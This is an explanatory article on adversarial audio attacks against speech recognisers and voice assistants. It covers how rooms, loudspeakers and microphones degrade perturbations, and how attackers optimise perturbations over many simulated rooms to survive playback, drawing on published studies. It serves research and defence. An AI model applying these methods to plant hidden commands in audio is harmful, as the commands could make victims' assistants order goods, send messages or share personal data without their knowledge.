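# Adversarial Audio Played Through Loudspeakers: How Rooms and Playback Equipment Affect Attacks on Voice Systems

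## Adversarial audio and the problem of playing it aloud

Adversarial audio is sound that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model misinterprets it while a person hears little or nothing unusual. The best-studied target is the speech recogniser, the software that turns speech into text in phones, smart speakers and dictation services. The attacker starts with an ordinary recording, called the carrier, which may be a spoken sentence or a piece of music, and adds a perturbation, a computed change that makes the recogniser output different words. If the recogniser is part of a voice assistant, those words can act as instructions. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists some possible consequences for people who unknowingly play such a file: ordering goods online, sending malicious messages or sharing personal data.

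Adversarial audio is a concern partly because sound spreads. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, point out that an altered image has to be in front of a camera, whereas a single playback over the loudspeakers of a business complex could reach every phone inside. They did not test this scenario, which also assumes that the perturbation still works after it has been played through a loudspeaker, crossed a room and been recorded by a microphone. The first attacks that could make a neural speech recogniser output any chosen sentence did not work under those conditions.

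### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each describing the air pressure at one instant. Speech is usually recorded at 16,000 numbers per second. Most recognisers first convert this list into a short-time spectrum, a record of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released publicly, does this. Whisper cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. A Fourier transform gives the energy at each frequency within a window. A bank of filters then adds up these energies in bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as human hearing works, and the logarithm of each total goes to a neural network.

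Speech recognisers differ in how they turn a spectrum into text. DeepSpeech, which appears in much of the early research on these attacks, divides each second into 50 frames and outputs, for each frame, a probability for every letter, for the space and for a "blank". The software then merges adjacent repeated symbols and deletes the blanks, so the frames a, a, b, blank, blank, b become "abb". The probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all the frame sequences that reduce to it. Whisper instead produces the text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the audio and on the text so far. Kaldi, an older but widely used toolkit, uses a neural network to estimate which speech sound is present at each moment and a separate search to find the most likely word sequence, as *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) describes.

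In all of these designs, the neural network scores how well a recording fits any proposed sentence, and an attacker can use calculus to find how a tiny change in any single sample of the recording would affect that score.

### Searching for a perturbation

Engineers train a recogniser by gradient descent. They compute a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct transcript a low probability, and shift the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. The attacker runs the same procedure on the recording. The parameters stay fixed, the attacker's sentence takes the place of the correct transcript, and each step changes the samples of the sound. In the general form that Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give, the attacker solves

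$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \alpha\,\lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert < \epsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the carrier, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $f$ is the recogniser and $y$ is the sentence the attacker wants it to output. The first term is the model's loss on that sentence. The second term penalises the size of the perturbation, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty. $\epsilon$ is a hard cap, usually on the largest change to any one sample.

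Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed how well adversarial audio works when the file goes straight into the model. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, starting with a loose cap on the perturbation and tightening it until the search found no further solution. They paired each of 100 recordings from a public speech collection with ten wrong sentences, and counted a success only when the output matched the wrong sentence exactly. They succeeded with every pair. The perturbation's peak was on average 31 decibels below the recording's peak, or about one thirty-fifth of its amplitude. Generating one example took roughly an hour on a single graphics card.

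The same method made the recogniser transcribe five-second clips of classical music as speech, but the perturbation had to be louder, at 20 decibels below the carrier. Hiding speech was easier, since a perturbation more than 45 decibels below the carrier could make the recogniser output nothing. A single large step along the gradient often suffices to fool an image classifier, but in audio it produced only arbitrary errors, because the conversion to spectra and the network's many successive operations make the response to a change far from linear. Producing a chosen sentence required thousands of small steps.

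Carlini and Wagner report, in a short passage on open questions, that none of these examples survived playback. They don't give the number of trials or describe the room or equipment, so this is an observation rather than a measured rate. Qin and colleagues later took examples made by the same method for a different recogniser and passed them through simulated rooms, where the success rate was 0%. The same simulated rooms degraded ordinary speech much less, raising the recogniser's errors from about 4 words in 100 to about 15.

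Playback through the air and the search for a perturbation both contribute to this fragility. A room adds delayed and weakened copies of a sound to the original, and the loudspeaker and microphone add noise and change the balance of frequencies. The search shrinks the perturbation to about the smallest size that still works, so the system only just recognises the altered recording as the target sentence. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to disturb normal recordings was enough to undo their attack. As Yakura and Sakuma describe it, an attack by direct input needs a waveform that fools the model, while an attack by playback needs one that still fools the model after changes the attacker cannot know in advance. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless expected later researchers to make their kind of attack work through loudspeakers, because the first studies of attacks on image classifiers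 had also ignored the physical world, and later ones showed that such attacks could work there. They also note that another kind of hidden voice command, synthesised from scratch rather than added to an existing recording, already worked through loudspeakers.

### Describing an attack

A digital attack feeds the sound file directly into the model or its programming interface, while an over-the-air attack plays the file through a loudspeaker and relies on the target's own microphone to pick it up. Schönherr and colleagues argue that adversarial audio is a real threat only if it works over the air. That is a fair standard for a smart speaker, but it seems too strict for a transcription service that accepts uploaded files, since an attacker can submit the audio without playing it aloud.

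A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can use them to compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, and has to find out by trial which changes help. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The experiments described so far are all white-box, but makers of commercial assistants do not normally publish their models' parameters. Black-box attacks were much harder in the early work. According to Yakura and Sakuma, the black-box attack on DeepSpeech available in 2018 could force it to output a chosen phrase of at most two words, even with direct input.

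A targeted attack tries to produce one particular output, while an untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong output. Untargeted attacks on speech systems are usually of little use because, as Carlini and Wagner note, an attacker gains nothing when "sentence" is transcribed as "sentense". Their results are also harder to interpret over the air, because rooms cause transcription errors even without an attack. Testers therefore have to play the unaltered carrier in the same room before they can attribute an error to the perturbation.

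### Measuring success

The success rate is the share of trials in which the attack meets its stated goal, so interpreting it requires knowing what counted as a trial. Carlini and Wagner report 100% for a thousand pairs of recording and sentence, with direct input. Yakura and Sakuma, who later got adversarial audio to work against DeepSpeech through a loudspeaker, also report 100%, but for six clips carrying three short phrases. They played each clip ten times in a meeting room with the microphone about half a metre away, and had chosen these clips from a larger pool because they succeeded every time. Both figures are correct, but the second is much weaker evidence of how often a new attempt would work.

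Word error rate gives credit for near misses. It counts the words that the recogniser substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$), and divides by the number of words in the reference transcript ($N$):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} .$$

If someone says "open the door" and the recogniser writes "open a door", the word error rate is one third. For unaltered speech, the reference is what the speaker said. Jurafsky and Martin give typical values from around 2023–24 of 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner-party conversation picked up by distant microphones, though part of the difference is that conversation is harder to transcribe than read speech, whatever the room. Papers on attacks sometimes instead use the sentence the attacker wants transcribed as the reference, as Qin and colleagues do, and a low rate then means the attack worked well.

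The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) describes how quiet the perturbation is. It compares the average power of the carrier, $P_x$, with that of the perturbation, $P_\delta$, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{P_\delta} .$$

One of Yakura and Sakuma's clips hides "hello world" in a Bach cello suite at 9.3 decibels, meaning the music has about 8.5 times the power of the perturbation. Across their six clips, the ratio ranged from 13.4 decibels down to 0.2, where the perturbation was almost as powerful as the music. These values can't be compared with Carlini and Wagner's 31 decibels, which compares the loudest single points of the two signals rather than their average power. A recording with one loud syllable and long pauses has a high peak but low average power, so no fixed rule converts one scale into the other. Neither number directly measures what a person hears, because the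 ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than to others and loud sounds can drown out quiet ones.

### Three requirements that compete

To threaten a voice assistant in someone's home, adversarial audio has to make the assistant recognize the attacker's sentence, still work when played through a loudspeaker, and go unnoticed by people nearby. Each of these is easy to achieve alone. A plain recording of a person speaking the command meets the first two requirements, but everyone in the room can hear the command.

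The conflict comes mostly from loudness. A stronger perturbation pushes the recording further into the range of sounds that the model transcribes as the target, so later distortion is less likely to push it out, but the perturbation is also easier to hear. Carlini and Wagner found this trade-off without using a loudspeaker. Their examples required about 10 decibels of extra perturbation to withstand faint synthetic noise, and about 15 to withstand MP3 compression. Yakura and Sakuma found the same trade-off in a real room. For "hello world" in the cello suite, a version that worked in six of ten plays through the loudspeaker needed only a little over half the perturbation power of the version that worked in all ten.

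Qin and colleagues' results are the clearest illustration because they varied the requirements separately. For some clips, they placed the perturbation at frequencies where louder parts of the carrier mask it from listeners. For others, they searched for a perturbation that worked across many simulated rooms. For the rest, they did both.

| How the clips were made | Exact target sentence in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise |
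|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 0% | 66% |
| Masking only | 0% | 23% |
| Simulated rooms only | 63% | 100% |
| Simulated rooms and masking | about 50% | 83% |

The first two rows come from one listening test and the last two from another. Listeners also reported noise in unaltered recordings, 19% of the time in the first test and 6% in the second. With direct input, the masked clips reached their target every time and sounded about as clean as the originals, but none worked in a simulated room. The clips that did work there were plainly noisy, and masking reduced the noise only somewhat while making the attack less successful. The remaining combination, a sound that survives playback and goes unnoticed but misses its target, is close to faint background noise that causes a recogniser to get a word wrong.

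Papers that describe their examples as unnoticeable do not always mean the same thing. Between 32% and 56% of the people who listened to Yakura and Sakuma's clips heard something abnormal, often describing it as poor sound quality, but none picked out the hidden phrase unprompted. Schönherr and colleagues apply a stricter test, objecting to some earlier over-the-air attacks because listeners can make out the command once they know what it is. An attack can therefore go unrecognized by unprompted listeners and still fail this stricter test.

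No single kind of study can check all of this. Acoustic theory explains what a given path does to any sound. Simulation can show whether a perturbation still works after a wide range of such paths, provided that the simulated rooms resemble real ones, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their robust clips did not fully work when played aloud. Laboratory playback shows whether an attack works in the rooms, at the distances and with the equipment tested. Tests on commercial assistants and on audio-language models, which are large language models that take sound as input, show whether an attack also works on a product whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. Listening tests measure what people notice. Defence tests measure how much harder a countermeasure makes the attack, ideally against an attacker who knows about it. Incident reports are the only evidence on whether anyone has used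 the technique outside research.

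## What a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone do to a sound

The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone each act roughly as a filter: they strengthen some frequencies, weaken others and spread the sound out in time. Acousticians describe such a filter by its impulse response, which is its output when the input is a single very short click. Every sample of a recording is in effect a small click, so the output for a whole recording is the sum of the responses to all its samples, each scaled by the sample's value and delayed by its position. This operation is convolution. For an input $s$ and an impulse response $h$ that lasts $M$ samples,

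$$(h*s)(n)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}h(m)\,s(n-m).$$

When an attacker plays a carrier $x$ with a perturbation $\delta$, the recogniser therefore receives

$$y = h_{\text{mic}} * h_{\text{room}} * h_{\text{spk}} * (x+\delta) + v .$$

Here $h_{\text{spk}}$ and $h_{\text{mic}}$ are the responses of the loudspeaker and microphone, $h_{\text{room}}$ is the room impulse response (RIR), and $v$ is noise from the surroundings and electronics. The RIR covers the direct sound and all the reflections between two particular points, so it changes whenever either device moves. It also depends on the walls, furniture and people present. Schönherr and colleagues consider it practically impossible to predict exactly.

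An attacker who knew the whole path from loudspeaker to microphone could account for it when searching for a perturbation. Chen, Shangguan and colleagues point out in *Room-Scale Over-the-Air Audio Adversarial Examples* that measuring the path would normally require hacking the target device first to obtain what its microphone picked up.

Chen and colleagues also measured parts of the path separately. They compared four receiving devices in an anechoic chamber, a room whose surfaces absorb almost all sound. The device responses were mild and similar, probably because makers design these products for human hearing, but they were enough to make Carlini and Wagner's examples fail even without room effects. Some later attacks compensate for the device response. The researchers then measured responses in an office, a corridor and an apartment. The responses had much in common from place to place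 at half a metre but were highly unpredictable at 8 metres.

### One reflection

A single reflection is enough to show why position matters so much. Suppose the microphone picks up the direct sound and then one copy of it, at a fraction $a$ of the amplitude and delayed by a time $\tau$. At frequency $f$, the combined amplitude relative to the direct sound alone is

$$|H(f)| = \sqrt{1+a^2+2a\cos(2\pi f\tau)} .$$

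If the copy arrives in step with the direct sound, the two add up. If it arrives half a cycle late, they partly cancel. For a reflection at half amplitude ($a=0.5$), the level changes as follows:

| Frequency | Reflection 1 ms late | Reflection 2 ms late |
|---|---|---|
| 250 Hz | +1.0 dB | −6.0 dB |
| 500 Hz | −6.0 dB | +3.5 dB |
| 750 Hz | +1.0 dB | −6.0 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | +3.5 dB | +3.5 dB |

A reflection delayed by 1 millisecond has travelled about 34 centimetres farther than the direct sound. If it comes from a wall directly behind the microphone, moving the microphone 17 centimetres away from that wall, towards the loudspeaker, adds another 34 centimetres to this difference and gives the values in the second column. This move alone changes the level at 500 Hz by 9.5 decibels.

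### Many reflections

A real room produces thousands of reflections, which arrive closer together and grow weaker over time. The reverberation time (RT60) is the time a sound takes to decay by 60 decibels, to a millionth of its power, after the source stops. Schönherr and colleagues varied the reverberation time between 0.42 and 0.65 seconds in a laboratory with adjustable acoustics.

RT60 describes how long reflections last, but their strength relative to the direct sound depends mostly on distance. The direct sound loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while the reflected sound is about equally strong throughout the room. The critical distance, in the definition that Allen and Berkley use in *Image method for efficiently simulating small-room acoustics* (1979), is the distance at which the two carry equal energy. For a source that radiates equally in all directions, a standard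 approximation is

$$r_c \approx 0.057\sqrt{V/\text{RT60}}\ \text{metres},$$

with the room's volume $V$ in cubic metres. Schönherr and colleagues' laboratory measured about 8 by 7 by 2.8 metres, which gives a critical distance of 1.1 metres at the shortest reverberation time. Their loudspeaker and microphone stood about 3 metres apart, so by this estimate the reflections carried roughly seven times the energy of the direct sound. At half a metre, the distance in Yakura and Sakuma's test, the direct sound in the same room would carry about five times the energy of the reflections. Loudspeakers that point at the microphone shift both figures towards the direct sound. Even so, a success at half a metre is weak evidence about an attack from across the room.

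### Why speech survives where a perturbation fails

Convolution treats the parts of a sum separately:

$$h*(x+\delta) = h*x + h*\delta .$$

The room therefore affects the carrier and the perturbation in the same way, and the ratio of their powers stays roughly the same unless they occupy very different frequencies. The difference in how well they survive depends more on the size of the pattern that the recogniser relies on.

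Take a frequency band in which the perturbation is 31 decibels weaker than the carrier. It can raise or lower the level in that band by at most a quarter of a decibel. The single reflection in the example changed some levels by 6 decibels, more than twenty times as much. A recogniser that works in ordinary rooms has to tolerate changes of this kind in speech, and it can, because the differences between speech sounds are large and recur over many windows. The perturbation has no such reserve, because the search tuned it to one exact input. (The perturbation can be relatively stronger in quiet passages, so a quarter of a decibel is an illustration and not a limit for the whole clip.)

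Reverberation also lasts much longer than a recogniser's 25-millisecond windows. A common approximation, which *Speech Dereverberation Using Nonnegative Convolutive Transfer Function and Spectro temporal Modeling* (2017) uses for the opposite purpose of removing reverberation, treats the spectrum of the received sound as a weighted sum of the current and earlier windows of the original:

$$Y(k,t)\approx\sum_{\tau} H(k,\tau)\,S(k,t-\tau),$$

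where $k$ is the frequency band, $t$ is the window, and the weights $H$ describe the room. With an RT60 of 0.42 seconds, the reverberant sound loses only 3.6 decibels in 25 milliseconds and about 14 in 100. Energy that the attacker meant for one window therefore leaks into many later ones. The carrier leaks too. Once a loud vowel stops, its reverberation needs about 140 milliseconds to fall by 20 decibels, and until then it can cover a perturbation of that strength in the pause that follows. Those pauses are where a quiet perturbation would otherwise have the most influence.

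Overlapping remnants add or cancel depending on their phases, the points their waves have reached in their cycles. *Mixed penalization in convolutive nonnegative matrix factorization for blind speech dereverberation* (2017) notes that these phases are highly sensitive to mild changes in reverberation. Two positions with the same RT60 can therefore give the same general blur but different fine structure.

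Measurements by Schönherr and colleagues suggest that late reflections matter to an attack. The researchers optimised perturbations with simulated rooms and played them at three reverberation times. The table gives word error rates measured against the attacker's sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack.

| Part of the simulated RIR used | RT60 0.42 s | RT60 0.51 s | RT60 0.65 s |
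|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 samples | 42.2% | 68.9% | 91.6% |
| First 8,192 samples | 33.3% | 42.0% | 68.7% |

At 16,000 samples per second, 512 samples cover 32 milliseconds and 8,192 cover about half a second. Including the later reflections helped at every setting, and helped more at the two longer reverberation times. But the results in each row still get worse as the reverberation time increases, and the perturbations in the second row were louder.

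Background noise works differently, because it adds energy unrelated to the carrier or the perturbation. If the perturbation is 30 decibels below the carrier and the room's noise is only 20 decibels below it, the noise has ten times the perturbation's power, yet speech 20 decibels above the noise is still easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues mixed noise into adversarial clips and fed them directly to the recogniser, which recovered nearly all the characters of the target sentence when the clip was more than 22 decibels above the noise. They consider noise the lesser obstacle, since an attacker can wait for a quiet moment. This requires control over when the sound is played, which an attacker who hides it in a video for strangers to play doesn't have.

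### What a fixed, linear model omits

According to *Mixed penalization in convolutive nonnegative matrix factorization for blind speech dereverberation*, a single convolution describes a room when the source and the microphone stay still and the sound is weak enough for non-linear effects to be insignificant. An attack may violate either condition.

A loudspeaker near its maximum volume no longer moves in proportion to the signal. In the simplest case its output contains a small squared term, $s + b s^2$. With $s = x+\delta$, the squared part becomes

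$$b(x+\delta)^2 = b x^2 + 2b\,x\delta + b\delta^2 .$$

The first term adds frequencies that the file never contained, such as a tone at twice the frequency of each tone in the carrier. The middle term multiplies the carrier by the perturbation, so the distortion of the perturbation depends on the carrier's value at that instant, and the two can no longer be treated separately. Playing the clip louder raises it above the room's noise but also increases the distortion. The file itself can also only hold values up to a maximum. Schönherr and colleagues excluded from their playback tests the clips that exceeded this maximum once they had added the perturbation.

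Phones and smart speakers also process what their microphones pick up before a recogniser receives it. Automatic gain control turns the level up after quiet passages and down after loud ones, so the same perturbation can arrive at different strengths within one clip. Noise suppression estimates the steady background and weakens the frequency bands that seem to contain little else, so it is especially likely to weaken a faint, noise-like perturbation. Devices with several microphones usually combine their signals to reinforce sound from one direction. Each microphone has its own RIR, and the combined filter changes when the device focuses on another direction.

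Echo cancellation matters mainly when the attack comes out of the target's own loudspeaker, such as in a song streamed by a smart speaker. The device has a copy of the audio it is playing and subtracts an estimate of it from the microphone signal, which removes some of both the carrier and the perturbation. It doesn't do this for sound from a television across the room. If the device then compresses the audio to send it to a server, the compression may discard detail that people can't hear, and a perturbation hidden by masking consists largely of such detail. All of these steps depend on the signal, so no single impulse response can represent them.

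The attacker also cannot control how the clip lines up with the recogniser's windows. If a new window starts every 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples, the clip can begin at any of 160 positions relative to the window. A listener would not notice a delay of half a window, but it changes every number in the spectrum. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, warn that a perturbation can overfit to one alignment, a problem that *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* had identified earlier.

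The clocks in the playing and recording devices may also run at slightly different speeds. If they differ by 50 parts per million, a five-second clip ends a quarter of a millisecond early or late, which is four samples at 16 kHz. Farina (2007), in *Advancements in impulse response measurements by sine sweeps*, found a larger effect when he wired a portable CD player directly to a computer. The clock mismatch skewed the measured response by about 8.5 milliseconds between low and high frequencies. He adds that two independent devices usually give clean results.

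People walking around a room change its reflections, and so do air movement and changes in temperature. Farina compared one 50-second measurement with the average of 50 one-second measurements. The two would have agreed if the sound's path had stayed constant. In the average, the late reflections were more than 10 decibels too weak around 5 to 6 kHz, because changes in the air had shifted their arrival times slightly and they partly cancelled. These shifts affect high frequencies most, because the same delay is a larger fraction of a shorter cycle. An attack that depended on the exact phase of late, high-pitched reflections could therefore work one minute and fail the next in an otherwise unchanged room.

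### Measuring a room's response

A click short enough to measure an RIR directly carries too little energy to stand out well from the noise. Farina instead plays a sweep, a tone that glides from very low to very high frequency over several seconds, and convolves the recording with a time-reversed copy of the sweep. This concentrates the energy of each frequency into a single moment, so a perfect wire would yield one sharp click, and a room adds its reflections after that click. An exponential sweep spends longer on low frequencies than on high ones, so the reversed copy needs a correction that rises by 3 decibels per octave.

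The exponential sweep also makes it possible to separate the loudspeaker's distortion from the main response. A 15-second sweep from 22 Hz to 22 kHz rises at a constant rate of one octave about every 1.5 seconds. If the loudspeaker distorts and adds a tone one octave above the one playing, this tone appears 1.5 seconds before the sweep reaches it. After the convolution, it forms a separate small response 1.5 seconds ahead of the main one, and the engineer can cut it off. Other test signals do not separate distortion so neatly. *A Survey of the Effects of Nonlinearity* compares several of them and finds that pseudo-random noise sequences scatter it through the whole response as small spikes.

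Removing loudspeaker distortion helps an acoustician study a concert hall, but it means that measured RIRs used to prepare or test an attack leave out an effect that real playback includes. Farina notes that an engineer can also measure the loudspeaker and microphone in an anechoic chamber and then either remove their linear effect from the RIR or leave it in. If it is left in, adding a device response to the RIR would count the equipment twice. The effect is also hard to remove completely, because the equipment's response varies with direction. Farina tested three twelve-sided loudspeakers, which are meant to radiate equally in all directions, and all three radiated irregularly above about 1 kHz.

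### Simulating a room with mirrored sources

Measurement takes time and access, so researchers often calculate RIRs instead, usually with the image source method. Acoustics Today (2020) traces the method's use in room acoustics to 1930 but credits Allen and Berkley with its widespread adoption. Sound that bounces off a flat wall reaches the microphone as if it had come straight from a mirror image of the loudspeaker, as far behind the wall as the loudspeaker is in front of it. A second bounce corresponds to a mirror image of that image, and so on. In a rectangular room these images form a regular lattice, which makes their positions easy to calculate.

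Each image contributes one click to the RIR. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland write the sum compactly, with $d$ here standing for an ideal click:

$$h(t)=\sum_i \frac{Q_i}{r_i}\; d\!\left(t-\frac{r_i}{c}\right).$$

The distance from image $i$ to the microphone is $r_i$, and $c$ is the speed of sound, so $r_i/c$ is the arrival time. The strength $Q_i$ is the product of the reflection coefficients of the walls the sound strikes on the way. A wall with a coefficient of 0.9 returns 90% of the sound pressure, so two such bounces leave 81%.

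Allen and Berkley's example room measured about 3 by 4.6 by 3.8 metres. Calculating the first 64 milliseconds of its response required 585 images, and the first 256 milliseconds required 37,500, because the number grows with the cube of the time. The longer calculation took their computer a minute. The model's reverberation times agreed well with a standard formula.

The method is exact for a rectangular room with perfectly rigid walls. For real walls, Allen and Berkley assumed that a surface reflects the same share of the sound at every angle and frequency, and they admitted that they did not fully understand the physical implications. They expected no serious errors between 100 Hz and 4 kHz in a typical office with fairly reflective walls, provided that neither the source nor the microphone was close to a wall, although they thought many of these conditions could be relaxed. Voice assistants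 can fall outside these conditions, because a smart speaker often stands on a shelf against a wall, and a recogniser that takes 16,000 samples per second uses frequencies up to 8 kHz.

The image source method also assumes mirror-like reflection from large, smooth surfaces, as course notes from McGill University explain, but bookshelves and furniture scatter sound in many directions. The simulator behind *VAST* (2016), a collection of virtual rooms, therefore adds a second algorithm that bounces rays randomly towards the receiver. Sound also bends around obstacles, an effect called diffraction. Ray-based methods cannot reproduce it, according to *Open-loop multi-channel inversion of room impulse response* (2011). *Simulating room transfer functions between transducers mounted on audio devices* (2023) extends the image source method to include diffraction around the casing that holds a loudspeaker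 or microphone, but still only for box-shaped rooms.

Simulating other room shapes takes more computation. *Pyroomacoustics* (2017), a widely available simulation package, handles any room with flat walls, but for these other shapes the number of images grows exponentially with the number of bounces, and the program has to check whether each image is visible from the microphone.

Schönherr and colleagues simulated only box-shaped rooms. Ten numbers define each simulated path: three for the size of the room, three each for the positions of the loudspeaker and the microphone, and one for the reverberation time. They concede that this may look too simple. However, an attacker only needs a set of simulated paths varied enough to include one close to the victim's room, not an accurate copy of that room. Varying the room's size can produce many different patterns of reflections, but it doesn't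 reproduce the effects of a distorting loudspeaker or a noise suppressor.

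## Optimising a perturbation over many simulated rooms

To find a perturbation that works in many rooms, researchers use expectation over transformation ("expectation" is the statistical term for an average). Athalye and colleagues introduced it for images in 2018. Their best-known example, which inspired Schönherr and colleagues, is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle from almost every angle. Athalye and colleagues optimised the turtle for all the views a camera might have of it, rather than altering a single photograph. For sound, room impulse responses take the place of camera angles.

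Yakura and Sakuma applied the idea to speech recognition later that year. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 still use it, but they differ in where they get the room responses and how many they use at once.

### Replacing one room with an average

If the attacker knew the exact impulse response $h$ of the path from loudspeaker to microphone, the search would be the same as for a digital attack, except that the recogniser would receive $h*(x+\delta)$ instead of $x+\delta$. Without that knowledge, the attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{H}$, which is a rule for drawing plausible impulse responses at random, and minimises the average loss over it:

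$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal{H},\;v\sim\mathcal{V}}\Big[\ell\big(f(h*(x+\delta)+v),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{such that}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert<\epsilon .$$

Here $y$ is the sentence the attacker wants, $v$ is noise drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{V}$, and $\epsilon$ caps the size of the perturbation. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over rooms and noise drawn from the two distributions.

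There are infinitely many such rooms, so in practice the attacker estimates the average from $N$ random draws:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(h_i*(x+\delta)+v_i),\,y\big).$$

Schönherr and colleagues use one room for ten steps of the search and then draw another. Ettenhofer and colleagues use eight rooms at every step. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, passes the clip through more than 700 simulated rooms at every step. A single room gives a rough estimate of the average across rooms, but the errors largely cancel over thousands of steps. Using more rooms makes each step more reliable but increases the computation in proportion.

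### One step of the search

With one room per step, the search repeats the following cycle:

1. The program draws an impulse response $h$ and some noise $v$.
2. It convolves the current clip $x+\delta$ with $h$ and adds $v$, which gives an estimate of what the microphone would pick up.
3. The recogniser processes this sound, and the program computes the loss on the attacker's sentence.
4. The program works backwards through the recogniser to find how each sample of the received sound affects the loss.
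5. It works backwards through the convolution to find how each sample of the perturbation affects the loss.
6. It changes the perturbation slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and cuts back any sample that exceeds the cap.

Only the fifth step is specific to playback. Let $g(n)$ be the effect on the loss of raising sample $n$ of the received sound. Sample $m$ of the perturbation reaches the microphone first as direct sound and then again with every reflection, so its total effect is the sum over all these arrivals, each weighted by its strength:

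$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta(m)}=\sum_{n} g(n)\,h(n-m).$$

Take a room with a single reflection at half amplitude, arriving 1 millisecond (16 samples) after the direct sound. The effect of sample $m$ is then $g(m)+0.5\,g(m+16)$. If the reflection arrives after 2 milliseconds, the effect is $g(m)+0.5\,g(m+32)$. Suppose that $g$ is 1 at the first of these three positions, −4 at the second and 2 at the third. The first room gives −1, so the attacker should raise the sample. The second gives +2, so the attacker should lower it. (In practice $g$ also changes from room to room.)

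Schönherr and colleagues added the convolution to the recogniser's neural network as an extra first layer, so that the usual training software could handle the whole calculation. They removed the layer for playback tests, because the real room convolves the audio itself.

### Why averaging works and what it costs

When a change to the perturbation helps in some rooms and hurts equally in others, its effects cancel in the average and the search leaves it out. Changes that help in almost every room accumulate over many steps.

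A simplified example shows why optimising over many rooms requires more power. Suppose the attacker can divide a fixed amount of power between two patterns of sound, P and Q. At full power, P lowers the loss by 4 units in half of the rooms and raises it by 4 in the other half, while Q lowers it by 1 unit in every room. If the attacker optimises for a single room where P helps, the best choice is to put 94% of the power into P. This lowers the loss by 4.1 units in that room but raises it by 3.6 in the rooms where P works against the attack. If the attacker optimises for the average, P's effects cancel out, so all the power goes into Q and the loss falls by 1 unit everywhere. To lower the loss by 4.1 units in every room, Q would need about 17 times the power, or 12 decibels more. A real recogniser does not respond this simply, but the same principle makes perturbations that work in many rooms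 louder than those made for direct input.

Energy patterns that last for several of the recogniser's windows probably behave like Q, because reverberation blurs them without reversing them. Details that depend on how the direct sound lines up with particular reflections behave more like P.

Ettenhofer and colleagues attacked one recogniser with and without averaging over simulated rooms. Averaging lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 22.7 decibels to 15.6, which means the perturbations had about five times the power. It also reduced the share of combinations of clip and target sentence for which the search found a working perturbation, from 94.5% to 71.5%. With averaging, the search succeeded for 98% of clips when the target was "Please open the door", but for only 48% when it was a sentence about changing opportunities. The number of words does not explain this difference, since the longest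 target, at nine words, was the second easiest.

More realistic reverberation can also make the perturbation louder. When Schönherr and colleagues lengthened their simulated impulse responses from 512 samples to 8,192, the signal-to-noise ratio, averaged over short segments, fell from 7.6 decibels to 3.2. The computation also took four times as long. With the shorter responses, a ten-second clip took about 80 minutes on an ordinary processor. Protopopov's search took just over two days to run 10,000 steps on a graphics processor, because each step covered all 700 rooms.

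### Average success and success in every room

An attack can have a low average loss and still fail in most rooms. An average of 1 over ten rooms could mean a loss of 1 in every room, in which case the recogniser might output a slightly wrong sentence in all ten. It could also mean a loss of 0.1 in nine rooms and 9.1 in the tenth, in which case the recogniser might output the exact target in nine. Researchers therefore minimise the average but use a separate test to decide when a clip is good enough.

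These tests vary in strictness. Schönherr and colleagues stop when the clip produces the exact target in one simulated room set aside for checking. Ettenhofer and colleagues keep the version that works in the most rooms out of eight, breaking ties by choosing the least audible. Qin and colleagues eventually require success in ten randomly drawn rooms, and Protopopov requires it in all 700.

Passing such a test overstates how well a clip will do in new rooms, because a search of several thousand steps allows many attempts. A perturbation that works in 63% of rooms would pass a fresh test of ten rooms about once in a hundred tries. Testing on the same 700 rooms that the search uses has a different weakness, since the perturbation may suit those rooms in particular.

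### Qin and colleagues' simulation study

Qin and colleagues published the most detailed early study of simulated rooms in 2019. They attacked Lingvo, then a state-of-the-art recogniser, which produces text piece by piece, as Whisper does. They assumed that the attacker knows Lingvo's parameters and the distribution of rooms that the victim's room comes from, but not the room itself. They used the image source method to simulate 1,000 random rooms to optimise the perturbation and another 100 to test it, varying the room size, the reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. The carriers were 100 recordings of people reading audiobooks, and each target was a full sentence about as long as the original.

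The search has two stages. The first lasts 2,000 steps and uses one random room per step. Whenever the clip produces the target in that room, the program tightens the cap on the perturbation. This gives a fairly quiet perturbation that works in at least one room. The second stage starts from that result, loosens the cap by a fixed amount and makes 4,000 smaller adjustments. It counts a clip as successful only if it works in all ten rooms of a newly drawn set.

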